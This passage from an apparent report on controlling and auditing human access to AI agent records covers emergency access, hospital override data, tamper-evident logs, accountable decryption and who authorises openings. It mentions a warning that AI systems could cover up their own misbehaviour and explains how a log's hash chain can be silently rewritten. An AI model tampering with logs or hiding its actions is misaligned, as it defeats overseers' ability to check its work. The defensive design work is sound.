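| 02:35 | Software searches other customers' payment orders for the same accounts | Identifiers of any matching runs (tier 1) |
| 03:20 | Access to the payment orders expires | Tier 1 only |

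The engineer stopped the agent without reading any protected content. Permission to stop an agent should therefore be separate from permission to open its record, and the engineer should always have permission to stop it. Stopping also meets Povey's conditions much better than reading does, because the vendor can undo a stop. A mistaken pause might delay a supplier's payment until morning. The vendor could let software pause the agent after the second flag. Pausing is safer than killing the program, since the log writer may still have an entry to save.

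In this example, the records need to be opened at 02:20 because money has already been sent. The fraud desk can try to hold recent transfers, but it needs to know the receiving accounts, which the flags omit by design. If the firm's contact had answered, they could have read the payment orders with their own permissions, and nobody would have needed emergency access.

The engineer does not need the user prompt, the emails or the reasoning text at 02:30. They may explain why the agent paid, but an explanation would not bring the money back, and the safety reviewer can get it through ordinary approval in the morning. The reasoning text is as sensitive as the carpenter's email, though the engineer may be most tempted to open it because a few lines might explain the payments. If payments continued after the engineer revoked the token, the engineer would next check the scaffolding logs, which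 the engineer is already allowed to open when investigating a fault.

Povey thought optimistic access suited health care, where people work together under time pressure, but not accounting and finance, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit. Emergency access should therefore let the engineer read payment orders but not issue new ones, even to reverse a fraudulent transfer.

### When the exception becomes routine

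Hospitals have long used break-glass access, and it can become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system with extensive exception access and found uses of that access "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

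*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of Norwegian access control in which 12,298 employees, about 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records.

The best-documented trial of break-glass access took place at Hospital S. João in Porto, where Ferreira helped to introduce it for reports containing genetic information (*Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, 2010). A 2005 Portuguese law restricted such information to a defined group, and the hospital put eleven doctors in it. Any other doctor who clicked on a genetic report saw a warning and had to give a reason to continue. The clinical board received a weekly list of the doctors who continued.

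Over eight months, 135 doctors broke the glass 562 times. In another 448 cases, doctors saw the warning and gave up. Ferreira reports that unauthorised access fell to 14%, from 25% in the same months a year earlier, when the hospital had no such control. These percentages appear to be openings divided by the number of genetic reports on file, which rose from 1,909 to 3,979. If so, unauthorised openings rose from about 480 to 562. Some of the doctors who gave up may have clicked by accident, because the list of reports didn't show which ones were genetic. The warning prevented unnecessary openings, but the trial can't show how many of those would have been snooping.

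The same arithmetic gives only about 160 openings by the eleven authorised doctors. Doctors therefore used the emergency route more than three times as often as the normal one. In 41% of cases they chose "urgency" as the reason, in 26% they chose a preset reason that they should belong to the authorised group, and in the rest they wrote their own. Among the written reasons, 44 were that the writer was one of the patient's doctors, 30 that the writer had ordered the test, and 19 that the writer belonged to the authorised group. None of these common reasons describes an emergency, and many more people were doing the work than the eleven the hospital had authorised for it.

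Frequent use of emergency access is evidence, but not proof, that the normal tiers don't match the work. People may also use it out of curiosity or because it is quicker than asking. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of studies on automated hospital drug cabinets, lists confusion about when staff may override, queues at the cabinet and late prescriptions among the causes of unnecessary overrides. The remedies include faster prescribing and asking nurses for the medical reason, so that administrators can see what to fix. The cabinets are meant to prevent medication errors rather than protect privacy, but a slow normal route would probably also lead engineers to use emergency access unnecessarily.

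Low use of emergency access doesn't prove that the tiers are right either. Riksrevisjonen found that Oslo and one other trust did not use emergency access at all. In one Oslo department, ordinary exception access already opened so much that it worked almost like emergency access.

The fix is to make the access needed in recurring emergencies a normal permission. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, concludes that access should follow the process of care. For agents, it could follow the process of handling an incident. If the 02:00 case happened three times in a month, the vendor could change its rules so that a payment flag automatically gives the on-call engineer an hour's access to the payment orders from the flagged run. The engineer would see no more than before, and break-glass access would again be reserved for unforeseen events.

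Hospitals need emergency openings because a patient's condition can worsen while a doctor waits for approval. Vendors should need them much less often, because an engineer can usually pause the agent during the wait.

### How many overrides anyone can review

In a proper review, the reviewer has to read the declared reason, compare the opened fields with the incident, speak to the engineer and decide whether the tiers need changing. If this takes 45 minutes and the vendor can spare ten hours a week, it can complete 13 full reviews a week.

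| Overrides a week | Hours needed for review | Share reviewed in ten hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.25 | 100% |
| 16 | 12 | 81% |
| 60 | 45 | 22% |
| 300 | 225 | 4% |

Porto had 16 overrides a week, which was already slightly too many to review. At 60 a week, an employee who uses an override to open a neighbour's record has a 78% chance that nobody reviews the override. If one override in a hundred is misuse, the reviewer sees a case of misuse about every eight weeks, among a hundred honest overrides, and will probably have stopped expecting any. The vendor could instead review all 60 by spending ten minutes on each, which is enough time to see that the engineer gave a reason but rarely enough to find out whether it was true.

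Reviewing every opening is impractical at the Norwegian volume. Spending five minutes on one opening for each of 50,000 records would take 4,167 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis, similarly concluded from a simulation that a large hospital can't audit all its exceptions and that checking even a few percent is a very large job.

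Hospitals did far less than that. Riksrevisjonen reports that North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years and another trust about ten a year, while Oslo alone had more than 100 million look-ups annually. Bergen reviewed its emergency log every month, which is feasible when a hospital keeps true emergencies separate from routine exceptions. All four trusts admitted that their checks were unlikely to catch snooping. One said the cases it had found came from specific suspicions and tips from patients. A vendor can't count on such tips, because the carpenter doesn't know the record exists. Software that picks out suspicious openings may help the reviewer choose which ones to check, but keeping the number of overrides low helps more.

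### Breaking the glass on a sealed record

If ordinary permissions protect a record, the system can give an engineer emergency ("break-glass") access by granting a permission. This doesn't work for a threshold seal. A 2-of-3 seal still needs two of its three key holders to open it, even if an engineer declares an emergency. Because this blocks an honest engineer who urgently needs the record as well as a dishonest one, the vendor has to arrange any emergency route before the agent writes the entry.

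The simplest arrangement is to pay holders to be on call. If each of three holders has a 5% chance of missing a night call instead of 40%, the chance of a blocked opening falls from 35% to 0.7%. This is urgent approval rather than break-glass access, because no one can open anything alone. It also costs the most, because holders must be on call every night for emergencies that may come twice a year.

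A second method lets a separate emergency key open selected fields, such as payment orders. The log writer wraps the entry key of each payment order twice, once for the threshold holders and once for the emergency key, which is stored in a hardware security module. It wraps the entry keys of emails and reasoning text only for the threshold holders. When an on-call engineer uses emergency access, the module sends the alerts and then unwraps the payment orders' entry keys for the named runs. If the vendor creates a new emergency key every day and destroys each one after three days, an intruder who defeats the module can read at most three days of payment orders. Those orders are still easier to steal than the rest of the record, so the emergency key should open only a few fields.

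The vendor could also make one of the three holders a server that sends the alerts and then contributes automatically to any emergency request for a permitted field. The engineer holds another share on a security key, and the two contributions together open the entry. But the engineer's share also works for ordinary openings, so the engineer and the third holder could together open anything in the archive.

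As a compromise, the server can wait 30 minutes before contributing. Any human holder can veto the request in that time, so only one needs to be awake. If each of three holders has a 40% chance of missing the alert, all three miss it 6.4% of the time. An intruder would choose the middle of the night to make this more likely. Half an hour may also be too long for the fraud desk, though not for an engineer investigating why an already paused agent misbehaved.

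The vendor may decide to have no emergency route for the emails and reasoning text. With 2-of-3 holders who are not on call, about one night request in three would then have to wait until morning. That is tolerable as long as the engineer can stop the agent without waiting for access.

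## Logging every opening and protecting that log

The vendor can let an engineer read payment orders at 02:20 only because somebody will check the opening the next day. That check depends on the access log, which records who opened which part of the agent record, when, why and on whose authority. If an administrator can read the carpenter's email and then delete the entry about it, the tiers and approvals don't restrain anyone who has that administrator's login.

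### What an entry must hold

When the safety reviewer opens the email about Northgate's new bank account, the log could gain an entry like this.

| Item | Example | Use to someone checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | The reviewer's name and the security key used to log in | Shows whom to question, and makes a borrowed login harder to hide |
| Authoriser | The safety manager, with a link to the signed approval | Shows whether the approval was real and came first |
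| Reason | Case 112, "find the source of the new account number" | Can be compared with the case file |
| Fields seen | Run identifier, tier 4, email 2 | Shows whether the reviewer stayed within the approval |
| Time | Opened 10:04, closed 10:11 | Can be compared with the grant's expiry and the reviewer's shifts |
| Exports | One PDF, its fingerprint and its destination | Helps to trace a leaked copy |

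"Fields seen" means fields displayed. The system can record what it sent to the reviewer's screen, but it can't detect whether the reviewer read it or photographed the screen.

The log also needs to record refused requests, searches, and changes to roles or rules. If it omits role changes, an administrator who briefly took the reviewer's role would look like an ordinary reviewer in it.

Log entries should identify the content that was opened without repeating it. An email's subject line can reveal the carpenter's operation just as the body can, and many more people will read the log than the emails. The software should write the entry before it displays any text, and refuse to open the record if the log can't accept the entry. A log failure could then block a legitimate opening, so the vendor needs a spare log server.

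### Chaining the entries

Suppose the log for case 112 has four entries, and the third is the one that somebody would like to lose.

| Entry | Person | Opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Safety reviewer | Payment order |
| 2 | Safety reviewer | Email about the new account |
| 3 | Administrator | The carpenter's email |
| 4 | Safety reviewer | Reasoning text |

In a hash chain, the software computes a short code for each entry from its text and the code before it:

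- h₁ = hash(entry 1)
- h₂ = hash(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = hash(h₂, entry 3)
- h₄ = hash(h₃, entry 4)

The latest code, h₄, is the head of the chain and depends on every entry. If the administrator changes entry 3 to "payment order", the new text no longer produces the stored h₃, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

But the administrator can recompute the chain too. They write the false entry 3, calculate a new h₃ and h₄, and save both over the old ones, which takes a computer well under a second and leaves no break in the chain. Deleting entry 3 and renumbering entry 4 works just as well. Only a copy of the old h₄ that the administrator can't reach can expose the change.

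Schneier and Kelsey's scheme erases the secret key used for each log entry, which makes it harder for an administrator to rewrite past entries undetected. But whoever runs the trusted machine can rebuild those keys, and in a small company that may be the same administrator.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A hash chain is also awkward to check. To show the joinery firm that entry 2 is in the log, the vendor would have to supply everything needed to recompute the chain from that entry to the head.

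A Merkle tree arranges the same hashes in pairs. The software first hashes each entry separately, giving L₁ to L₄, and then combines them:

- P = hash(L₁, L₂)
- Q = hash(L₃, L₄)
- root = hash(P, Q)

The root serves the same purpose as h₄ in the chain. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the vendor sends the firm the entry, L₁ and Q. The firm hashes the entry to get L₂, combines it with L₁ to get P, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The firm learns nothing useful about the other three openings. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash.

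Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a tamper-evident log for a setting where nobody trusts the party running it. In their example of a log with 80 million entries, proving that a randomly chosen entry is present might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their prototype did it in 3 kilobytes.

The log's operator also had to prove that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose an auditor saved the root, P, when the log had only two entries. The operator now sends Q and the new root. The auditor combines P with Q, and if the result matches the new root, nobody has altered entries 1 and 2 since.

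Neither proof shows that a list of entries is complete. The vendor could show the firm entry 2 and omit another opening of the same firm's records. Crosby and Wallach's remedy is to label every branch of the tree with a summary of the entries below it, such as the customers concerned, and to include the labels in the hashes. The vendor then has to show the firm every branch whose label includes the firm, and can prove that the labels on the other branches don't include it.

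### Publishing the head

This works only if a party outside the administrator's control, called a witness, has the earlier heads. The witness stores each head with the date, and before accepting a new one it asks for proof that the new log extends the old. It never needs to see an entry, so a competitor, a university or a newspaper could do the job. Surety, an American timestamping company, began printing its hashes in the classified pages of the New York Times in 1995.

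The administrator can still rewrite anything logged since the last published head, so publishing a head once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to change. The administrator can also keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to customers. Each version is consistent with what its readers saw before, so nobody notices unless the auditor and a customer compare heads or everyone takes the head from the same public place.

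Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection adds. Their system logs an agent's actions rather than people's openings of its record, but the hashing is the same for both. It chains each action to the previous one, builds a Merkle tree for every hundred actions, and posts a 32-byte code for each batch to a public blockchain. They tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, which had no successor to expose them, but adding the trees caught those. Only comparison with the blockchain detected forked copies of the log.

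The perfect score for the trees applies only if the tree still holds the original hashes. An administrator who can rewrite both the entries and the tree would pass that check, so in the vendor's case, detecting tampering depends mostly on the published head.

Publishing costs very little. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate from a trial on a test network that posting 1,000 heads would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, compared with nearly $6,900 on Ethereum itself. At the lower price, the vendor could post one every hour for about $20 a year. It should post on a fixed schedule even when nobody has opened anything. Otherwise, the public could infer from a head posted at 02:21 that someone had opened a record at 02:20.

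The vendor may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that one is worth having when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. If they have, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler. The vendor has a contract with every customer, so it could name a witness there, or email each day's log head to all 200 customers and rely on some of them to keep it.

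Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, adds a numbered, chained row to a table for every decision about an agent's tool calls. One function reports the first break in the chain, and another returns the chain's head, but the operator is responsible for storing the head elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges that if nobody does this, a privileged user could rewrite the whole table without detection.

The gateway also makes it possible to delete personal data from a log that nobody may change. Each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted content itself, so the custodian can erase the content when its retention period ends, log the erasure as a new row, and still verify the chain. A plain fingerprint doesn't protect short values, however. A British bank account number has eight digits, so anyone with its fingerprint can recover it by trying all hundred million possibilities. Hashing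 the number together with a random string, and deleting the string along with the content, prevents this.

METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, so logging systems need protection from the agents they record as well as from people. Kodathala's log runs on a separate host where the agent has no login. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their recorder can't detect actions that never pass through it. The recorder also omits the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it, so it could only supplement a full agent record.

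The access log has the same gap. Hashes protect the entries in it, but opening a record through a back door creates no entry.

### Who logs the readers of the log

The access log is also sensitive. It shows which customers are under investigation and how staff spend their day, and an employee who has been snooping might read it to find out whether anyone has noticed. The vendor therefore has to restrict and log access to the access log, and then presumably to the log of that access, with no obvious stopping point.

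In practice, each log is much shorter than the one it tracks. If staff open twenty records a week, the access log grows by about a thousand entries a year. Perhaps three people need to read it, and each reading adds one line to a second log, say a hundred lines a year. Someone outside the vendor, such as an auditor, can read all hundred in an afternoon. The vendor doesn't need a third log, because nothing in the second needs to be restricted from that auditor, who can keep a full copy.

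Whoever administers the last log can edit it, so the archive and the access log should run on separate machines with different administrators. Neither group should have a login to the other's system, so that hiding an opening takes at least two people. In NIST's catalogue, AU-9(2) calls for storing audit records on a physically separate system, and AU-9(4) calls for limiting the management of logging to a subset of privileged users. The outside witness protects against collusion between the two groups, because neither can change a head that the witness already holds.

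### Decryption that leaves evidence

A technical seal lets the vendor make the log entry a condition of decryption. Mark Ryan's *Making Decryption Accountable* (2017) describes a protocol in which nobody can decrypt data without leaving evidence that the people who encrypted it can find later. A tamper-resistant device stores only the private key and the head of a Merkle log. The protocol would work as follows for the fraudster's email.

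1. The vendor's software adds the reviewer's request, including the email's wrapped entry key, to the log. This produces a new head.
2. The reviewer sends the device the wrapped key, the new head and two proofs. One shows that the request is in the new log, and the other that the new log extends the one whose head the device remembers.
3. The device checks both proofs, replaces the old head with the new one, and only then unwraps the entry key.

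The vendor can't quietly remove the request afterwards. A log without it would not extend the device's stored head, so the device would reject every later request. The vendor might instead hide the current log and show customers an old copy. To prevent this, a customer can send the device a random number to sign together with its current head. The customer can then demand the log that matches that head.

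This closes the gap left by hashing, since an opening that skips the log produces no readable text. It shifts trust to the device and its maker, and attacks like TEE.fail are a reason to be cautious about both. The log records only that the device released a key, so an employee who keeps the key can read the same email again next year without creating another entry. If the key is split among several holders, each can check the proofs before contributing, but a quorum that colludes can skip the check.

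Some openings have to stay secret for a while, even from the people they concern. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) deals with an extreme case. American judges issue electronic surveillance orders under seal and often forbid the technology company to tell the user. One judge had suggested that courts publish a cover sheet with a few facts about each sealed case. The paper's system achieves something similar with commitments. A commitment is a code computed from a document and a random number. It reveals nothing about the document, but it prevents the person who made it from later substituting a different document.

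The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger. The investigators do the same for the demand they send to the company, and the company does the same for its response. Each can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof can show, for example, that the investigators demanded no more than the order allows. The judges can also compute totals together, such as the number of orders of a certain kind, without disclosing any single court's figures. Frankle and colleagues showed that this runs fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

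A custodian could use the commitments without the rest of the system for courts. A vendor that investigates a customer for suspected fraud can post a commitment to the log entry during the investigation and reveal the entry when the case closes, so the customer knows that the vendor didn't write the reason afterwards. The system for courts is stronger because three institutions with different interests post about the same event, and a company's response with no matching order would stand out. If a vendor approves, opens and posts by itself, no other institution's posts can contradict its account.

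### Finding the improper opening

An accurate log can contain many improper openings that nobody notices. Someone has to find them, and the hospitals that gave up on checking their logs show that reading every entry is unrealistic.

Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) uses software to look for an innocent reason for each opening. If a doctor opened a patient's record, the hospital's database probably has an appointment, prescription or referral that connects them. The software turns such connections into general templates, such as "the patient had an appointment with the person who opened the record", and can discover common templates by itself. It also infers which employees work together, because a nurse may open the record of a patient whose appointment was with a doctor on the same team. If an opening fits a template, the hospital can show the patient the explanation,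 and a human checks the openings that fit none.

In a week of logs from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which recorded about 4.5 million openings, the method explained over 94% of them. That still leaves up to 270,000 openings a week for people to review.

The explanations are also weaker than the percentage suggests. One template accepts an opening because the same employee had opened the same record before, so if a snooper's first opening goes undetected, the template will accept any later ones. Fabbri and LeFevre tested how often the templates would excuse an improper opening by pairing employees with patients at random, but real snoopers look up colleagues, relatives and neighbours. The templates are likely to find an innocent connection between an employee and a colleague from the same ward.

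The vendor has an easier job, because with twenty openings a week the same rate would leave about one unexplained. It could use templates to check whether software had flagged the run, whether the customer had reported a problem, and whether the engineer was on call that night. A case number is a poor explanation on its own, because the reviewer may have created the case. The vendor should accept only explanations from data that the person who opened the record could not have written, such as the customer's complaint.

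### What the person concerned may learn

The carpenter could spot an improper opening faster than any software because he knows which of the vendor's employees lives next door, but the law determines whether he can see the log. Two European cases from Finland set out much of what he could expect.

The applicant in *I v Finland* (2008) was a nurse with HIV who worked at the public hospital that treated her. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues had read her patient record, which staff could open freely at the time. Her contract was not renewed in 1995, and the next year she asked the authorities to find out who had looked. The hospital couldn't tell them because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed by department rather than by person, and erased these when the file went back to the archive. The Finnish courts rejected her claim for damages because she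 could not prove that anyone had looked without good reason.

The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of a nurse's right to private life. It held that the state had to provide practical and effective protection against unauthorised access to her file, and that a chance to sue afterwards was not enough. The Court also observed that she would have been in a better position in the Finnish courts if the hospital had restricted access properly or logged everyone who opened the file. The ruling binds states, so it doesn't directly oblige a private vendor to keep a log, but it makes it hard for a custodian to argue that a complaint fails for lack of proof when the custodian never recorded who opened the file.

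A log did exist in *Pankki S*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in June 2023. A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who they were, when they had looked and why. The bank said it had been checking for a conflict of interest but refused to name the employees.

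The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person to learn the dates and purposes of such consultations. It does not entitle that person to the names of employees who acted under the employer's authority and on its instructions, unless the person needs the names to exercise their rights effectively. Even then, the employees' own rights must be weighed. The case did not involve an employee snooping in records, who would hardly be acting on the employer's instructions.

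So the carpenter could probably learn that someone at the vendor opened his email on a certain date for case 112, but not that the person was his neighbour. If the stated reason makes no sense, he has grounds to ask for more information. The vendor can answer him only if it can search the log by the people mentioned in a record, since they never used the agent and may not appear in the record's metadata.

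A log deleted after 30 days, along with the agent records, would have helped neither the nurse, who asked four years after she first became suspicious, nor the bank's customer, who asked more than four years after the consultations. Since log entries contain none of the records' content, the custodian can more easily justify keeping them for several years after deleting the records.

### The enzyme and the transcripts

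A dispute that began in September 2026 shows how much a log would have to prove before an outsider could rely on it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted into a gene-editing tool. About 950 agents had searched a DNA database for roughly 21 hours.

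Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. The team had used Claude for much of that work. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), extensions also let Claude reach parts of his project files on Google Drive and his Slack messages. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in an interview that Sabah republished, that he can't tell whether Claude drew on his team's work.

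Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' input and that its molecular biology team has no access to such records, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). This may well be true, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) found nothing in the reporting that resolves the question. The reply makes several claims, and each needs different evidence.

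| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The biology team had no permission to open transcripts | A dated history of every team member's roles and grants | Borrowed logins and back doors |
| Nobody opened Mestre's transcripts and passed on the contents | Every opening of his team's transcripts, by anyone at the company | Openings that bypassed the log |
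| Claude was not trained on the transcripts | Fingerprints of all the training data, and a log of what the training software read | Summaries or paraphrases of the transcripts |
| The agents did not retrieve the material during the search | The full agent records of the search | Anything the model already knew from training |

"Cannot access" is a claim about permissions, and a screenshot of today's settings is little evidence of what they were last spring. The log would also have to identify individuals rather than teams, which the Finnish hospital's system failed to do. Anthropic's announcement describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, so an outsider would want to know whether the people who prepare training data count as part of the "molecular biology team" and which records they can open.

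To account for the openings, Anthropic could show Mestre every log entry about his team's accounts and use a labelled Merkle tree to prove that none is missing, without exposing other users. This would be convincing only if a witness had stored the log's heads before 23 September. A company can fabricate a consistent chain in an afternoon, so a head first published after the dispute began would prove nothing about the months before it. Ruling out an unlogged opening would also have required a seal like Ryan's on the transcripts from the day Mestre's team wrote them.

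As a user in the EU, Mestre could more simply ask Anthropic when and why his personal data was consulted, which would probably cover the transcripts in his own account. *Pankki S* supports such a request. Anthropic would answer from its own log, so he would get a formal statement, with legal consequences if it were false, but no independent proof.

The access log mostly doesn't cover the training claim, because copying a million transcripts into a training set doesn't count as an opening. The custodian also has to log what software reads. Mestre made similar demands in the interview that Sabah republished, saying that researchers need a clear separation between the data a model processes while working for them and the data used to train it, along with auditable control over which connected services an agent can reach.

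Even a complete set of logs would not settle who deserves credit for the discovery. According to Bot Mutiny, Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that many researchers know about these systems. The company's scientists, or the model, could therefore have learned about them without anyone opening a transcript.

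## Deciding who may authorise an opening

Every entry in the vendor's access log names an authoriser, and so far that has been the vendor's own safety manager. This works for most faults, but not when the vendor may be at fault, because the manager then decides whether anyone can read the evidence.

### Four jobs

Each opening involves four roles. The requester names the runs and gives a reason. The authoriser decides whether the reason is good enough. The key holders check the authoriser's signature, then help decrypt the records. An auditor reviews the opening afterwards and compares what was read with what the authoriser allowed.

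Organisations often merge these jobs. If requesters can authorise themselves, they need only type an excuse, as in the Norwegian hospitals. An authoriser who controls enough key shares can open records without any request. If the authoriser also does the audit, nobody else checks whether the permission was a mistake.

Although nothing opens without the key holders, they should leave authorisation to others and check only that the right people have signed and that the encrypted items match the request. To judge each request, they would have to read the case file, and so would learn that the joinery firm has lost money and whom it suspects. These checks let them stop an opening that nobody authorised, but not a bad decision.

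A vendor with a dozen employees can't find four independent people for every request. At minimum, the requester and the authoriser should be different people, and somebody outside the company should either do the audit or hold enough key shares to block an opening.

### Who could decide

The table compares six possible authorisers for the invoice run. The speeds are rough guesses.

| Authoriser | Knowledge of the record | Speed | Independence | Answers to |
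| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's staff | High | Minutes, if on call | Low if the vendor may be at fault | Employer, customers, data protection regulator |
| Business customer | Knows its own payments, not the software | Hours | Low in a dispute with the vendor or its own staff | Its owners and employees |
| Affected user | Knows what they asked for | Unpredictable | Low if their own conduct is in question | Nobody |
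| Outside trustee or panel | Low at first, better with practice | A day or two | High if the vendor can't dismiss or underpay it | Whoever signed its contract |
| Regulator | Good on the law, variable on the software | Weeks | High, though it may also be the requester | Courts and parliament |
| Judge | Low without expert help | Days to months | High | Higher courts |

The affected user may have the most to lose from an opening, but is a poor choice as sole authoriser. The bookkeeper may have left the firm by the time Northgate rings, or may have caused the loss. The bookkeeper also can't consent on the carpenter's behalf.

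### When the custodian is the suspect

The record could show that the vendor's software had ignored a warning about the sender's address. The vendor might then owe the joinery firm £4,180, and the vendor's 199 other customers would want to know whether their agents had the same fault. A vendor that controls openings could refuse the request, delay it until the retention period ends, or open only the parts that make the bookkeeper look careless. Ezell and colleagues note that developers know their systems best but have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

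A custodian can also mislead people without planning to. In July 2026, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees how British public authorities use covert powers, summarised a case from outside AI in *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Someone at MI5, the domestic security service, had broken the policy of neither confirming nor denying an agent's role while talking to a BBC journalist. MI5 then falsely assured the High Court, a tribunal and IPCO that it had kept to the policy. Its own file on the agent held evidence that should have made staff look further. Some people at MI5 knew the truth, but the lawyers assumed that everyone who supplied facts understood the duty to disclose them.

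MI5 had a record, staff who could read it and a legal duty of candour, but the false account persisted. Someone other than the custodian therefore needs the power to have a record opened.

That person should also decide which records are relevant. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes how IPCO inspectors asked to see documents that the Foreign Office had cited in its applications. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, saying they fell outside IPCO's remit, and the department offered a summary of his conclusions instead. IPCO received the documents that September, ten months after the inspection, when a new Foreign Secretary had taken over and IPCO had formally requested them under its power to compel disclosure. A private panel can compel disclosure only if the vendor's contracts give it that power.

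### Why the custodian should keep some control

The vendor's safety manager can tell whether a smaller set of records would satisfy a request for "scaffolding logs from one run", which an outsider can't easily judge, and can answer while the fault is still doing damage. The vendor also has a duty to keep all its customers' records secure, and every extra authoriser is another person whom an intruder can impersonate, bribe or trick.

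Some investigations involve several customers. If nine firms' agents have paid the same new account, one of those firms may be a front for the fraudster. A rule requiring every customer's consent would let that firm block the investigation.

If an outside panel refuses an opening and the agent keeps paying the wrong account, customers will blame the vendor. A vendor can reasonably object to bearing that risk without a say in the decision.

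These are good reasons to let the vendor authorise openings for repairs and security, with an audit afterwards. They are much weaker when the vendor's own conduct is in question. In that case, the vendor can advise the authoriser on technical matters without needing a veto.

### Asking the customer

Cloud companies already sell a form of customer approval. Microsoft calls its version Customer Lockbox. In Microsoft 365, it covers email, files, chats and everything users have exchanged with Copilot. A support engineer who needs to see a customer's content must file a request, which a Microsoft manager has to approve. The customer's designated approver then gets an email and signs in to allow or refuse access. Access lasts at most four hours, and the customer can look up the engineer's actions in its audit log.

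If nobody answers a request within 12 hours, it expires and counts as refused. A request that arrives at 18:00 on a Friday therefore expires at 06:00 on Saturday. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a request stays open for four days.

The request gives the approver only the organisation, the service, a support ticket number, a start time and a duration. An approver who wants more detail has to contact Microsoft and quote the ticket number. The joinery firm would therefore be approving something like "the mail service, for four hours", when the safety reviewer needs only one email. The notification is also an obvious target for forgery, and Microsoft leaves sign-in links out of the Microsoft 365 version.

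Customers get this protection only if they have the right subscription and switch it on. ASD's *Blueprint for Secure Cloud*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, warns that without it, Microsoft's engineers need only the company's internal approval to open content.

The exceptions matter more for agent records. On Azure, Microsoft doesn't ask for the customer's approval in emergencies that need urgent action to restore a service, prevent data loss, or investigate a security or abuse incident. It also doesn't ask when an engineer comes across customer data by accident or when an outside authority makes a legal demand. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, confirmed in April that these exceptions still applied and that the scheme covers Azure OpenAI. Many openings of an agent's record would be security or abuse investigations, so the emergency exception could cover a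 large share of them.

Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes a similar product with stronger technical controls. The customer can revoke an approval at any time. Google holds the key that signs approvals by default, but a customer can supply its own and have Google process administrative access only when the approval is signed with that key. To deal with an urgent outage, Google may approve a request automatically and log that it did so. Google has switched off automatic approval for customers on two of its European and partner-run "sovereign" services, so a provider can evidently run a cloud without this exception, though outages may last longer.

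Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists further exceptions that also apply to approvals. Google doesn't seek the customer's approval when the law forbids it to tell the customer, when the customer's own settings have already let Google's staff in, or when its standard automated systems do the reading. An agent vendor that copied this list could scan records with its standard automated systems without the customer's permission.

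Customer approval suits repairs, where the customer wants the fault fixed and suffers the consequences of refusing. It protects people inside the customer's firm poorly, because the firm's approver also decides for the bookkeeper and the carpenter.

### What counts as independent

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has ruled on how independent of the requester an authoriser must be. Its *Judgment in Case C-746/18 H. K. v Prokuratuur* (2021) concerns H. K., whom an Estonian court had sentenced to two years in prison for theft, using another person's bank card, and violence against people involved in court proceedings. Part of the evidence came from telephone companies' data about H. K.'s communications. Estonian law let the public prosecutor's office authorise investigators to access such data.

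The Court held that a court or an independent administrative body must review a reasoned request before the authorities get access, or within a short time in urgent cases. The reviewing body must be a third party in relation to the requester. In criminal matters, it must also have no part in the investigation and be neutral towards the parties. The Estonian prosecutor's office met neither requirement because it directed the investigation and could bring the case to trial.

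Estonia's supreme court also asked whether access to a short period or a small amount of data might need less justification. The Court said no, if the data could still allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. Wanting to see only one email is a similarly weak argument for opening an agent's record.

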